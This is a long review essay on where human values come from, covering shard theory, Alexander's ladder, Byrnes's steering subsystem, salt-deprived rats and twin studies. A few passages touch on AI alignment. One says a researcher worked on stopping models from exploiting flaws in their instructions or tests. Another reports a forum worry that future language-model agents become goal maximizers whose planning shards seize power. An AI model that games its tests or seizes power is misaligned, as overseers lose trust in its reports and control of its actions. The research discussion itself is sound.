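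Shard theory also requires some prior specification. The sugar circuit exists before the baby has learned any heuristic, so Tooby and colleagues could include it in their inborn core. Unlike them, Pope and Turner think the core consists of fairly crude reward circuits, partly because they doubt that genes can attach a drive directly to a concept the baby hasn't learned yet. On their view, values such as friendship and fairness have to develop from these circuits.

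CHAI gives friendship as an example. A person sees a friend smile, the smile triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. This explains joke-telling well, but it is harder to explain why someone sits with a friend who is too ill to smile. Presumably the friend's well-being has accompanied smiles so often that it now triggers reward itself, but this requires much more learning than the juice example, and nobody has traced it step by step.

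### Alexander's ladder

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reached a similar view through a different argument in Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* (2018). He notes that people have to decide whom to punish, what to eat and where to live, and that children and chimpanzees face versions of these problems too. Very few of them could work out the right answers from first principles, so they rely on heuristics. Some heuristics are instincts, some come from culture, and some are absorbed by children before they are old enough to think about them. He divides people's relations to a heuristic into four ascending levels.

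| Rung | Punishment | Nature |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | Working out which penalties deter antisocial behaviour | More plants and less bare rock mean more food |
| Emotional experience | Anger at someone who wrongs you | Contentment among plants, gloom among concrete |
| Reified essence | Justice: the world is out of balance while a crime goes unavenged | The idea of "Nature" |
| Endorsed value | Wrongdoers must suffer, even if this prevents no crime | Nature deserves protection, even if this benefits no human |

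To reify something is to treat it as a real thing in the world, as people do with the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Game theorists can show that cooperation survives better where people retaliate against cheats, but a robbed chimpanzee gets angry without having to understand this. People find the same anger so compelling that they explain it by something outside themselves, believing that a thief deserves to suffer and that a debt remains until he does. Some people come to endorse this idea beyond the purpose it once served, and would punish a murderer even on the last day of the world, when there was no one left to deter.

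People come to value nature in the same way. Alexander suggests that the closest thing to a concrete lot in a chimpanzee's world is a desert or a lava flow, where food and shelter are scarce, so a dislike of such places was once useful. People can now order food to a concrete lot, but they still dislike it. The hiker's contentment in a forest belongs on the second rung and her idea of wilderness on the third. Her sorrow over a paved valley she will never visit belongs on the fourth, because the valley could not feed her or even please her.

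Anger came before the explicit model of punishment, so the rungs are not in historical order. Scholars worked out much later what the anger had been good for. If Alexander's stories are right, the explicit model describes the design specification, and the second-rung heuristics are how evolution or culture met it. A defender of the specification-first account could agree, but the specification does not contain the endorsed value. Selection for deterrence can explain why people are angry at murderers without making "punish even when it deters no one" part of what selection was for.

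Alexander also applies the ladder to his own preferred morality. Helping others once brought a person allies and status, so people evolved to feel empathy. They then came to treat the object of that feeling as a real thing, "utility", and some endorse maximizing it even for wild animals and strangers on other continents, who will never repay them. He concludes that all values are crystallized heuristics at some level, and whether this gives anyone a reason to give up a value is a separate question.

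### Disagreement as a difference of rung

Alexander's larger aim is to explain why people disagree about values. He thinks they mostly share the same heuristics but differ in how far up the ladder they have carried them. His main example is sexual purity. Some people ask a partner to be tested for sexually transmitted diseases but do not care how many previous partners that person has had. Others understand the biology equally well but still care about purity for its own sake. Alexander puts the first group near the explicit model and the second near the endorsed value. He finds traces of both in himself, since he knows he cannot catch HIV from infected blood left on a chair but would still rather not touch it.

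Alexander suggests several things that move people along the ladder. Education makes explicit models easier to use. Experience can make a heuristic more compelling. His great-grandmother, who was usually forgiving, became more vengeful after someone close to her was murdered. People also rely more on a heuristic when they care about the system it protects. In studies he cites, American liberals became much more willing to say that people should respect authority when the authority was the leadership of an environmental group. Alexander calls these studies questionable and preliminary. He proposes pairs of questions that would make a fairer test, such as asking about orders from a chief executive and then from a union leader.

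The commenter Fluffy Buffalo objected that the ladder assumes everyone shares the aim at the bottom. Telling a devout believer that she really wants an orderly society, not submission to God, is condescending. It also doesn't explain why someone else would dread her ideal society. Others replied that few people lack the common aims. That may be true of avoiding disease, but it is much less obvious for religion or politics.

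The ladder has another gap, even where the aims are common. If one person endorses punishment for its own sake and another endorses relieving suffering for its own sake, they are on the same rung, and they disagree because they have crystallized different heuristics. Alexander sees the problem and says that fundamental differences in values start to look more plausible again here. His account of education and experience helps to explain how far someone carries a heuristic, but it explains less about which of two heuristics prevails when both are on the top rung.

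He also relies on stories about what each heuristic was for. To support the view that purity rules guarded against disease, he cites evidence that about 10% of city-dwellers had syphilis before antibiotics. This shows that the danger was large enough to matter, but the rules could have arisen for another reason, such as to control inheritance. If so, the explicit model on the bottom rung is wrong, though a person could still have moved from disgust to an endorsed value in the way he describes.

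### Strangers, shocks and sunflowers

Pope and Turner test shard theory against familiar facts about behaviour. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would give the same sum to save a child far away. Pope and Turner think learning is enough to explain the difference, without the common explanation that humans evolved in small groups where neighbours helped one another and outsiders were often dangerous. People have mostly been rewarded for helping children face to face, perhaps through a circuit that responds to smiles. Shards are most active in situations like those that formed them, so knowing that a child exists somewhere activates the shard less than seeing her does.

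They read Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the same way. An experimenter ordered participants to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person. About 65% went to the highest voltage when the victim was in another room, but only 30% did when they had to hold the victim's hand to the shock plate. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, the figure fell to about 20%. A victim within reach resembles the situations in which people learned not to hurt others, and an authority in the room resembles those in which they learned to obey.

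Pope and Turner call results like these retrodictions, since everyone knew the facts before the theory existed. A retrodiction can still support a theory if the opposite result would have counted against it. That is partly true here, because shard theory could not easily explain people caring more about strangers who were further away. But the small-group explanation predicts the same preference in the drowning child case, and so does the observation that suffering upsets people more when they can see it. Separating these explanations would require comparing people with different histories of reward. If shard theory is right, children whose families praised them for years for sending money abroad should show less of a preference for nearby strangers, even when their genes and their knowledge of distant suffering are much like everyone else's.

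To show that their theory does not explain everything, Pope and Turner invent the false claim that people become timid when tall sunflowers surround them. They look for past rewards that could have produced this timidity, find only pleasant associations with sunflowers, and conclude that the shard does not exist. But the theory could easily explain the effect if it were real. Children spend years among taller people and are rewarded for doing what those people ask, so standing among taller plants might make an adult timid because it resembles situations where deference was rewarded. The theory rules out the sunflower effect only if one already knows which past situations count as similar, and Pope and Turner give no measure of similarity.

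### Hiding the Oreo

Pope gives a more distinctive example, in which someone who wants to stay healthy puts the Oreos where she cannot see them. If she assigned a fixed value of 5 to eating an Oreo and 7 to sticking to her diet, she would leave the Oreo alone wherever it was and gain nothing by hiding it. But if the Oreo's value rises to 9 when she can see it, she has a reason to hide it while she still values her diet more. Pope would expect this behaviour if different situations activate different shards. A single utility function could also produce it by counting the discomfort of resisting, but the contextual explanation is simpler, and it also covers people who hide the packet and then eat all the Oreos when they find it.

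Pope had suggested that people rarely choose food by asking what sort of person they want to be. Filan offers himself as a counterexample, since he is a vegan who rules out meat on principle when he reads a menu. Pope replies that this is unusual and that people may learn a preference for symmetry among their beliefs, which pushes them to extend moral concern from humans to animals. He adds that a thought can trigger a shard, which can then influence the next thought. For example, a shard might respond to a rude thought and steer the person away from it before she does anything others could see or reward.

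These additions let shard theory cover principled people, but they also make it harder to test, because it now relies on internal contexts and rewards that no one can observe. Pope objects to utility functions for a similar reason. Any system, even a rock, maximizes some utility function if one can choose the function afterwards, so calling a person a maximizer predicts nothing. Shard theory's "contextual influences on decisions" can describe nearly as many systems. Fabien Roger raises a related point about artificial agents. He compares the theory to the design of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, in which one component estimates how good a position is. Shard theory in effect replaces that component with a collection of shards. But the component is a neural network, and neural networks often learn things that depend on context anyway, so Roger doubts that the shards add any predictive power.

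When Filan asks what the theory implies about human values, Pope answers that they resemble negotiated coalitions more than a single final objective. He once thought that shards would make every trade that benefited them all, giving a person something like a consistent utility function. He now thinks this would take far too much computation, since a person would have to predict every situation they might meet and how strongly each shard would be active in it. His main conclusion is that a simple learning process can produce very complicated values.

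If that process depends heavily on each person's experience, people with very different experiences should have very different values. Yet Pope himself sees little difference between the morality of blind and sighted people, even though blind people receive much less information about the world and evolution is unlikely to have produced special adaptations for blindness. He infers that people can learn morality from quite varied data. He cites no measurements, and the similarity could also come from a core of inborn values that needs little visual input to develop, or from shared language and shared parents.

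Pope and Turner say embarrassment is the case they cannot explain. Someone sends a drunken text, remembers it the next morning and feels awful, and the feeling makes her less likely to do it again. Something in her brain has therefore triggered a penalty. Text messages did not exist when the human brain evolved, and the message did nothing to her body that a simple circuit could detect, as a taste bud detects sugar. The penalty seems to depend on what she thinks other people now think of her. A great many human values involve other people's opinions, so this gap in shard theory is much larger than the example suggests. The theory explains how values grow once rewards arrive, but not what triggers some of the most important rewards.

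### From theory to experiments

In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with what psychologists and neuroscientists know about learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make people's values less tied to the situations in which they learned them. For example, the hiker feels sorrow for the valley she has never seen, although shard theory implies that her concern should be weakest there because she has never had a picnic in it.

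Turner says he got stuck and burned out before he could develop the theory beyond its basics, so he decided to look for experimental results instead. He and several colleagues studied a small neural network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, and altering different internal channels had different effects on where it went. Turner takes this as evidence that real systems can develop several situational goals. The experiment makes the idea of shards more concrete, but a network that has only ever solved mazes is very different from a child. As of 2026 Turner still helps run Team Shard, a mentoring group whose participants do experimental work on AI alignment. One participant worked on a way to stop models from exploiting flaws in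 their instructions or tests.

Opinion about shard theory remains divided. The forum thread *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* revisited the theory after language models began to write out their reasoning. It begins with nine theses that another writer, LawrenceC, had drawn from the theory, including that value formation depends heavily on the path of learning and that shards capable of planning will seize power from the rest. A critic in the thread calls shard theory "dangerously incomplete" and thinks it describes animals better than adult humans. The critic is mainly concerned with future AI systems built on language models. As these systems become more intelligent and reflective, the critic expects them to become maximizers of some goal or to treat reward itself as their target, as some people already seem to do when they seek fun and excitement.

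The thesis about seizing power raises a similar possibility for people. If planning shards do take over, an adult might be far more consistent than the baby with the juice, and the theory would mainly describe how she became so. The person who started the thread was unsure whether the theory was meant to do more than that. Neither side offers much evidence about how consistent adults are.

The same disagreement came up in the comments on *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a March 2026 post that describes language models as large collections of simple heuristics. David Mannheim wrote that humans mostly use shallow heuristics too. The reply was that people, to the extent that they are agents at all, also search deliberately among possible plans. Both can be true of the hiker, who turns uphill at the fork without thinking but also spends an evening working out how to save the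 marsh.

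## How genes could steer values they cannot describe

### The inaccessibility argument

Pope and Turner doubt that genes can attach a drive to a concept. Turner (2022) introduces their argument with an engineering problem in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. A team wants to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn a concept of trees during training, but nobody can say beforehand which parts of its network will encode that concept, so the team can't write a program in advance to read off how many trees the AI believes there are. Turner thinks genes face the same problem with a child's brain.

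1. People's concepts belong to their world model, which is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out with more or less random local wiring.
2. A learned concept such as death therefore forms at no predictable place. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.
3. Genes can wire an inborn circuit only to places that are predictable before any learning happens.
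4. So genes cannot build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, and only then, and makes her afraid.

Genes can still wire circuits to the senses. Turner accepts the idea of an inborn detector for cute faces because the retina's nerve cells are in predictable places, and the baby's sugar circuit is possible for the same reason. He also accepts that genes help to build the whole adult brain, including its concept of death, but he argues that they can't supply a detector for that concept, or for being scammed, thinking about one's family, or meeting someone of higher status. If he is right, the inborn core that Tooby and colleagues describe can contain a crude visual cue for snakes, but nothing that depends on an adult concept.

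Turner presents this as a strong inference, not a proof. He first put the chance that genes have access to several such mental events below 4%. He raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo and later lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s debate. Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking of newly hatched chicks innate, and Daniel Lehrman answered with research that traced it to movements inside the egg. The debate is a good reason not to treat "innate" as an explanation, but weak evidence about whether genes can access a concept.

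### Which premise each critic denies

In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller rejects the first premise. He cites brain-imaging studies that found genetic influences on structure and function in every area of the brain, including the cortex. Byrnes replies that the word "locally" is important to the premise. He agrees that genes mostly fix the large-scale layout of the cortex, which biases each region towards learning certain kinds of patterns. An untrained image-recognition network also has a fixed layout, with each layer connected to the next, but still has to learn everything it will recognize.

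In the forum discussion of Turner's essay, another critic suggests that people inherit a coarse world model with a few concepts already in it, such as "other humans", and that learning only refines it. Rewards could then attach to the coarse concept from the start. The argument would not apply to any concept on the inherited list, but the critic infers the list from a mathematical theory of agency and has no evidence from brains. The same discussion contains evidence that experience shapes even basic vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. American undergraduates saw the two lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari saw no illusion.

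A few people deny the second premise, arguing that because everyone learns edges before shapes and shapes before people, the concept of a person may always end up in about the same position relative to other concepts. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit that checked the place where sighted people have the person concept would miss it in blind people, yet blind people care about others. One commenter objects that nobody knows how brain anatomy corresponds to computation, so the anatomy could differ while whatever the circuit checks stays the same. That is possible, but there is still no known way for the circuit to find the concept.

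Most of the critics attack the third premise, arguing that genes might not need to specify in advance where the brain will represent a concept. One suggests that genes could pick out a concept by examples. If they somehow encoded ten pictures of trees, a grown brain could find whichever neuron responded most strongly to all ten. The critic doesn't think genes encode literal pictures, but thinks the same method could single out death as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to act. Turner replied that most of these clues are also concepts the genome can't access. Someone else pointed out that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. People could also work out that death is bad from the other things they want, since a dead person gets none of them.

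Another proposal is that a simple inborn detector only has to match the right concept for a short time. A newly hatched chick follows something large, close and moving, which is nearly always a parent. Once it has learned what its parent looks like, it no longer needs the crude cue. The proposal also predicts chicks' mistakes, such as attaching themselves to a person or a glider that appears at the right moment. Turner objects that chicks only have to recognize something they can see, so the example does not involve an inaccessible concept. He could not think of a cue that would reliably detect being cheated.

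Genes may also steer values through brain circuits older than the cortex. Animals managed hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex. According to a critic in the same discussion, evolution connected the cortex to these older circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, and the cortex learned to predict their signals. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon then sets off the old fear response. Turner conceded that his essay should have discussed this, but he asked for evidence that the link extends to abstract concepts, which nobody in the discussion supplied.

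Some of this disagreement is over the word "directly", as one participant complained, because people differ on whether a roundabout method counts as specification. Pope and Turner accept that genes influence what people value. They want to know how, because an engineer might be able to copy the method.

### Two subsystems

Steven Byrnes has given the most detailed answer. He agrees that genes can't wire fear to the particular neurons that will later encode death, but he thinks they can cause the brain to learn such connections.

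Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random contents and learns within a lifetime. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify what it does. It contains the innate drives, and Byrnes thinks people have dozens of them. For example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

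Byrnes guesses that fully describing the inherited reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. A person has roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between neurons, so genes can't list the connections one by one. These figures fit a division in which genes supply a compact set of drives and people learn the details from experience. They don't prove that people learn everything else, because a short program can generate an enormous pattern.

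The two parts then have to communicate. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, first published in 2022, Byrnes imagines feeling stung when an acquaintance called Rita says something about politics that implies he is stupid. He thinks the sting comes from an innate drive to feel liked and admired, partly because children crave admiration very early and adults crave it even when it brings them nothing. He would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly admired him than to learn the same of an obscure official who could do more for his career.

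But his understanding of Rita, politics and implied insults is a pattern of activity in a cortex that learned all these things from scratch. The pattern has no label that the hypothalamus could use. Something must connect learned concepts to the inborn reactions that suit them, and Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Learning alone doesn't explain the connection, because a learning process also needs a signal for when it is right.

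### From a crude detector to a learned fear

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sets out his solution, which is easiest to follow with the example of spiders. The brainstem contains a crude detector that responds to skittering blobs. It also responds to centipedes, and it misses a venomous spider that sits still. When it fires, it causes a jolt of arousal, even in someone who has no concept of a spider.

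The detector also trains a predictor in the learning subsystem. The predictor receives whatever is active in the cortex and tries to anticipate the jolt. Write $x$ for the activity of the concept "spider" (1 when the person is thinking of one), $w$ for the strength of its connection to the predictor, and $y$ for the brainstem's signal. A standard learning rule is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - wx)\,x,$$

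where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose that $w$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.5. Each time the person sees a skittering spider, $x$ and $y$ are both 1, so $w$ rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The predictor's output can set off the same jolt as the detector. If a friend now says there is a spider behind her, she feels most of the jolt with nothing in view. The rule would work equally well if the concept were somewhere else in her cortex, so the genes never needed to know where it was.

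This arrangement has two faults. If she was daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared, she would learn to fear the singer. And if the predictor kept learning while she only imagined a spider, $w$ would drop from 0.875 to about 0.44 the first time, because the detector doesn't respond to imagined spiders and $y$ would be 0. She could then get rid of the fear by imagining spiders repeatedly.

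Involuntary attention deals with both. When the detector fires, it turns her eyes and thoughts to the spider and interrupts the daydream. Byrnes also proposes that the predictor learns only while she is attending to what she sees. It still produces an output when she remembers or imagines a spider, but $\eta$ is then zero, so her fear does not change.

Attention may also explain the fears that Tooby and colleagues cite as evidence for a core with definite content. A commenter on Turner's essay says that research on snakes and spiders has shifted from the idea of an inborn fear of them to that of an inborn tendency to look at shapes like theirs. Children who keep noticing snakes have more chances to learn to fear them, so they would fear snakes more readily than cars even though their genes contain no description of a snake.

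Byrnes explains imprinting in the same way. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling's brain detects something roughly like a mother, and this trains a predictor on the object's appearance. The training then stops permanently, which would explain why a gosling that imprints on a boot stays attached to it. Byrnes has not studied the imprinting research closely and offers the account only as plausible.

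### Sympathy reward and approval reward

Another person's feelings are a harder case, because no sense organ detects them. Byrnes's account begins with crude detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. These switch on a signal in the steering subsystem that roughly means "thinking of a person", and a predictor can also switch it on when the person is absent.

A second predictor has learned from the owner's body what stress, pain and pleasure are like. Byrnes suggests that when the "person" signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second, so any feeling the cortex represents at that moment belongs to its idea of the other person. If the owner's boss, Zoe, looks stressed, the predictor gives the output for stress, and because the "person" signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the stress as Zoe's. The steering subsystem can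 use this output because it already handles stress, whereas it could never use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

The reaction depends on two more quantities. One records whether the other person feels like a friend or an enemy, and the other how much seems to be at stake. In simplified form, the reward is

$$R \approx a \times f \times p,$$

where $p$ is the pleasure the other person seems to feel (negative for suffering), $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $a$ is the level of arousal. If a friend is in pain, so that $p = -1$ and $f = 1$, and $a$ is 2, the reward is $-2$. If an enemy is in the same pain it is $+2$.

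In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the results into four kinds of reward according to whom the other person is thinking about.

| | Thinking about something else | Thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: I want her to be happy | Approval reward: I want her to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want him to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight |

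The desire for approval doesn't need a separate circuit. Eye contact is one trigger for the "person" signal, and someone who makes eye contact with us is usually thinking about us. The circuit is therefore often active when the other person's pleasure or displeasure is about us, and we learn to want people to be pleased with us specifically.

Approval reward explains the embarrassment over a drunken text that shard theory left unexplained. In Byrnes's account, the sender thinks of her friend reading the text, her cortex represents the friend as appalled, and the steering subsystem responds to that feeling. In his pleasant example, a person realizes an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment and gets the reward at that moment. Sympathy reward similarly applies to a friend who is too ill to smile, because the circuit responds to how she seems to feel.

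The account also predicts that sympathy won't always lead people to help. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, but looking away relieves that feeling as well as helping does, and so does deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter, or is really fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, and that they help as often as they do partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

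Byrnes doesn't think that people with a lot of sympathy should also have a strong wish for approval, even if one circuit produces both. He suggests that a person who barely reacts to a stranger across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn to want approval. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because different histories of attention could explain almost any mixture of the two.

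Byrnes acknowledges that this account is speculative. He is confident of the two subsystems, the crude detectors and the predictors, less confident of how the brain reads other people's feelings, and least confident of the particular social circuits. He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the "person" signal or the friend-and-enemy neurons might be. He argues that the brain reads feelings this way partly because he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. The May 2026 preprint version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* relies on the same components, including visual detection in the brainstem and supervised learning in the amygdala, and still describes the account as a sketch. The spider mechanism shows that genes can steer a learned concept without specifying where it is in the brain, but whether human sympathy works this way is an open question.

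### Salt and the rats that had never liked it

An experiment on rats gives firmer evidence that inherited appetites can change the value of something learned. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats in a chamber with metal levers that slid out of the walls. One lever appeared with a sound, such as a tone, and then a tube delivered a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall appeared with a different sound and was followed by sugar water. A third predicted nothing. The rats received the liquids regardless of what they did.

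Over at least 50 of these pairings, the rats came to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, which these rats had never experienced, and the next day presented the levers again without any liquid.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever. More than 80% of them made the mouth movements they make for pleasant tastes, although this salt had only ever tasted disgusting to them. When Robinson and Berridge later gave them the salt solution, they showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier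 day. Five days after the test, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

If a cue's value came only from past rewards, a lever stored as bad should have stayed bad until the rats tasted the salt in their new state and revised the estimate over several trials. The learning rule behind the baby's juice habit would not predict that the rats would approach the salt lever either, because it strengthens whatever came before a reward, and approaching that lever had never led to one. Robinson and Berridge concede that learning to approach the sugar lever may have helped the rats find a lever attractive, but a general liking for levers would also have drawn them to the third one.

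Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In a simplified form, the attraction of a cue $s_t$ is

$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the value learned in the past, $\kappa$ represents the present state of the body and brain, and the last term covers what follows later. In the state in which the rats learned, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a lever with a learned value of $-2$ and nothing to follow stays at $-2$. If the lack of sodium raises $\kappa$ to about 148, the logarithm is 5 and the lever jumps to $+3$ with no new learning.

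The equation reproduces the reversal, but it doesn't explain why only the salt lever's value changed. A general rise in $\kappa$ would have made the third lever attractive too. Something must link the lack of sodium to saltiness in particular. The rats had never lacked sodium before, so they couldn't have learned that link and presumably inherited it. They did have to learn that the lever predicted salt, but an inherited appetite determined the value of that prediction on the day, much as the setpoint model of Juechems and Summerfield would suggest.

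Shard theory can include a sodium appetite among its hard-wired reward circuits, but its mechanism implies that the craving should have attached to the lever only after the rats had tasted salt and received the reward. Byrnes's division explains the result better, because the steering subsystem can judge a predicted taste by the body's current state. The result does not weaken the inaccessibility argument, since taste reaches the brain at predictable places.

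Rats don't always revalue salt so quickly. Robinson and Berridge note that when rats must choose an action by remembering how good its outcome was, they often need to taste salt again while deprived of it before they will work for it. They think the lever mattered because it was a distinct cue that the rats' brains could make attractive. Other experiments with cues had similar results. Zhang and colleagues describe salt-deprived rats that sought out a bitter or sour liquid that had once been mixed with salt, even though they had not yet tasted salt while deprived. This is only weak evidence about values like fairness, because salt is a bodily need with its own taste and fairness is not.

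### What twins can and cannot show

Miller mainly objects that shard theory gives genes too small a role. He reads it as close to a "blank slate" view, in which people inherit a few crude, shared rewards and develop their values from experience. He argues that if this were true, genes should explain little of the difference in people's values, but twin studies find that values are heritable.

In such studies, if $r_{MZ}$ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and $r_{DZ}$ the correlation between fraternal twins, a simple estimate of heritability is

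$$h^2 \approx 2\,(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}).$$

For example, correlations of 0.60 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins would give a heritability estimate of 0.50. Doubling the difference accounts for the genes that fraternal twins share. Chang and colleagues' 46% for the desire to be in nature is an estimate of this type. Pope, who says he has not studied the field much, replied to Miller that he would have guessed about 50% for any trait, including values. He was surprised that anyone saw shard theory as a blank-slate view. He thinks the theory rules out extreme genetic determinism but otherwise predicts no particular heritability.

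Shard theory can allow high heritability because heritability is a ratio of variances:

$$h^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(E)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(G)$ is the variation between people that comes from genetic differences and $\mathrm{Var}(E)$ is the rest. If both are 4, heritability is 50%. If every school then began taking its pupils to the woods once a week, their experience of nature would differ less. Should $\mathrm{Var}(E)$ drop to 1, heritability would rise to 80% without a change in anyone's genes.

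The figure also doesn't show how the genes have their effect. Identical twins might inherit an unusual dislike of loud noise. Each discovers that forests are quiet, spends her weekends in them and comes to love them. A researcher would correctly record a heritable love of forests, even though the twins inherited nothing about forests and learned to love them because they shared a reward function.

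Miller also argues that if genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience shapes the rest, genes should matter less as people grow older, but the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. Byrnes finds the rise unsurprising. He imagines a girl called Alice whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who never hears any in a sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she comes across the ideas and adopts them. Innate rewards also change with development, as sex drive does at puberty. Byrnes's explanation is plausible for the general pattern, though he admits he has no idea what sort of innate reward would predispose anyone to authoritarianism.

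In the twin study by Chang and colleagues, shared upbringing hardly mattered, which is a more awkward result for shard theory than heritability is. Twins raised together have the same parents, who presumably praise and punish many of the same things. If a person's values depend on her history of rewards, that shared history should make twins somewhat more similar than their genes alone would. Pope and Turner could answer that each child in a family gets different rewards, or that the effects fade with age. Studies of younger twins that measured praise directly would help settle the question.

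Miller also disputes the inaccessibility argument itself. He says genes build hearts and spines without scanning the finished organ to see where it is, so they shouldn't need to scan a brain for its concept of death. Pope replies that the argument limits which mechanisms could work, as chemistry limits what a cell can do, but doesn't deny that some mechanism does. Pope is more convincing here, because a spine develops in the same place in everyone, so other tissues can grow to meet it, whereas a concept of being swindled has no such fixed position. Miller is more convincing when he says that researchers have explained a great deal of animal behaviour by asking what problem it solves, often without knowing the wiring. If people everywhere reliably become jealous or resent cheats, the lack of a known mechanism is a poor reason to deny that selection shaped the result.

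One commenter on Turner's essay suggests that more direct evidence would be a gene whose only effect on behaviour was to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Finding one would mean that genes have fine control over something at the level of that concept, even if indirectly. It would be hard to show that the gene had no other effect, for instance on boldness or general sensitivity to reward.

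### Which versions of "genes specify values" survive

Prior specification is hardest to defend in the version where genes hold a list of adult values, each attached to its concept. Nobody has described a working mechanism for this, and the closest proposals, such as picking out concepts by examples, remain thought experiments. The heritability of values doesn't favor this version, because inherited differences in simple rewards could produce the same estimates.

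Genes seem to specify some of what is good or bad for a body in a given state. The sodium-starved rats wanted what the lever predicted before they could have learned from experience that it was good. This fits Tooby and colleagues' argument that some valuation has to come before learning.

The interesting view is the intermediate one, that genes arrange for people to acquire certain values in any normal childhood. Miller points out that evolutionary psychologists have long expected genes to rely on whatever the environment reliably provides. Every surviving infant has had people around it, with faces, voices and moods. An inherited circuit that responds to these cues could lead nearly everyone to want approval, even though no gene describes approval. Tooby and colleagues would correctly call such a value inborn, and Turner would also be right to say that genes had not specified it directly.

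How much this version can explain depends on circuits that nobody has found yet. It could explain why the hiker wanted her father's praise when she named a bird, and why she liked the sound of water. It doesn't account for her concept of wilderness, or for why she thinks a valley should be left alone even if it pleases nobody.

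## Values learned from language and culture

The hiker learned the word "wilderness" from her father and the books she read as a child, and by the time she was grown she knew that the people around her thought wild places deserved respect. Children learn about justice, freedom and honour in the same way, from how other people use the words, often in praise or blame. On this view, most of the values people name when asked began as concepts they picked up from others, and they came to want what those concepts describe only later.

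### Knowing about honour before wanting it

Beren Millidge's version begins with prediction, and much of what a child's brain has to predict is talk. Adults often talk about right and wrong to explain what people do, judge them, or instruct children. A child with a concept of fairness can predict this talk better than one without it, so she forms the concept for the same reason she forms the concept of a chair. At this stage she can understand fairness without caring about it, just as a historian can know exactly which acts a samurai would have found shameful without feeling any shame about them herself.

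Concepts acquire feeling through a learned estimate of how rewarding they are, which gives similar scores to similar concepts. In a toy version, the brain represents each concept by two numbers, $(x_1, x_2)$, and the concept's score is $x_1$. "Good" is at $(1, 0)$ and scores 1, while "thrift" is at $(0, 1)$ and scores 0. If a girl's parents keep mentioning thrift and goodness together, learning to predict their speech will move "thrift" towards "good". Once it reaches $(0.6, 0.8)$, it scores 0.6, although thrift has never brought her any reward. Millidge thinks that almost all propaganda works like this. He also thinks it explains why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions are correlated, because anyone who likes one of a party's policies will keep hearing about it alongside the others.

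When people are hungry or in danger, strong rewards and penalties guide what they do. People in rich countries are seldom in that position, and Millidge thinks they instead fall back on asking what they should do. They answer using their world model, which they learned from the people around them. Before a difficult conversation, for example, someone can imagine what an honest friend would say and then say it, without any reward for doing so. The cortex may also send signals back to the brain's reward system, so that honesty starts to feel good. Eventually honesty becomes a habit of thought, which can persist even after the person stops valuing honesty.

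Millidge calls his account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. It easily explains why people sometimes change their values after reading a book or moving to another country, which would be surprising if values were only old habits. It explains less well why the question "what should I do?" motivates anyone. Millidge says value concepts attach to reward easily because they are so prominent in people's minds, but "treason" and "cruelty" are prominent too, so prominence doesn't explain why some concepts attract people and others repel them. Praise and blame presumably make the difference, but then people must already care about praise, as Byrnes's approval reward would make them do. Millidge disagrees with Byrnes mainly because he thinks the values we would want in an AI come from language and culture, and that the brain's basic reward circuits explain little about them.

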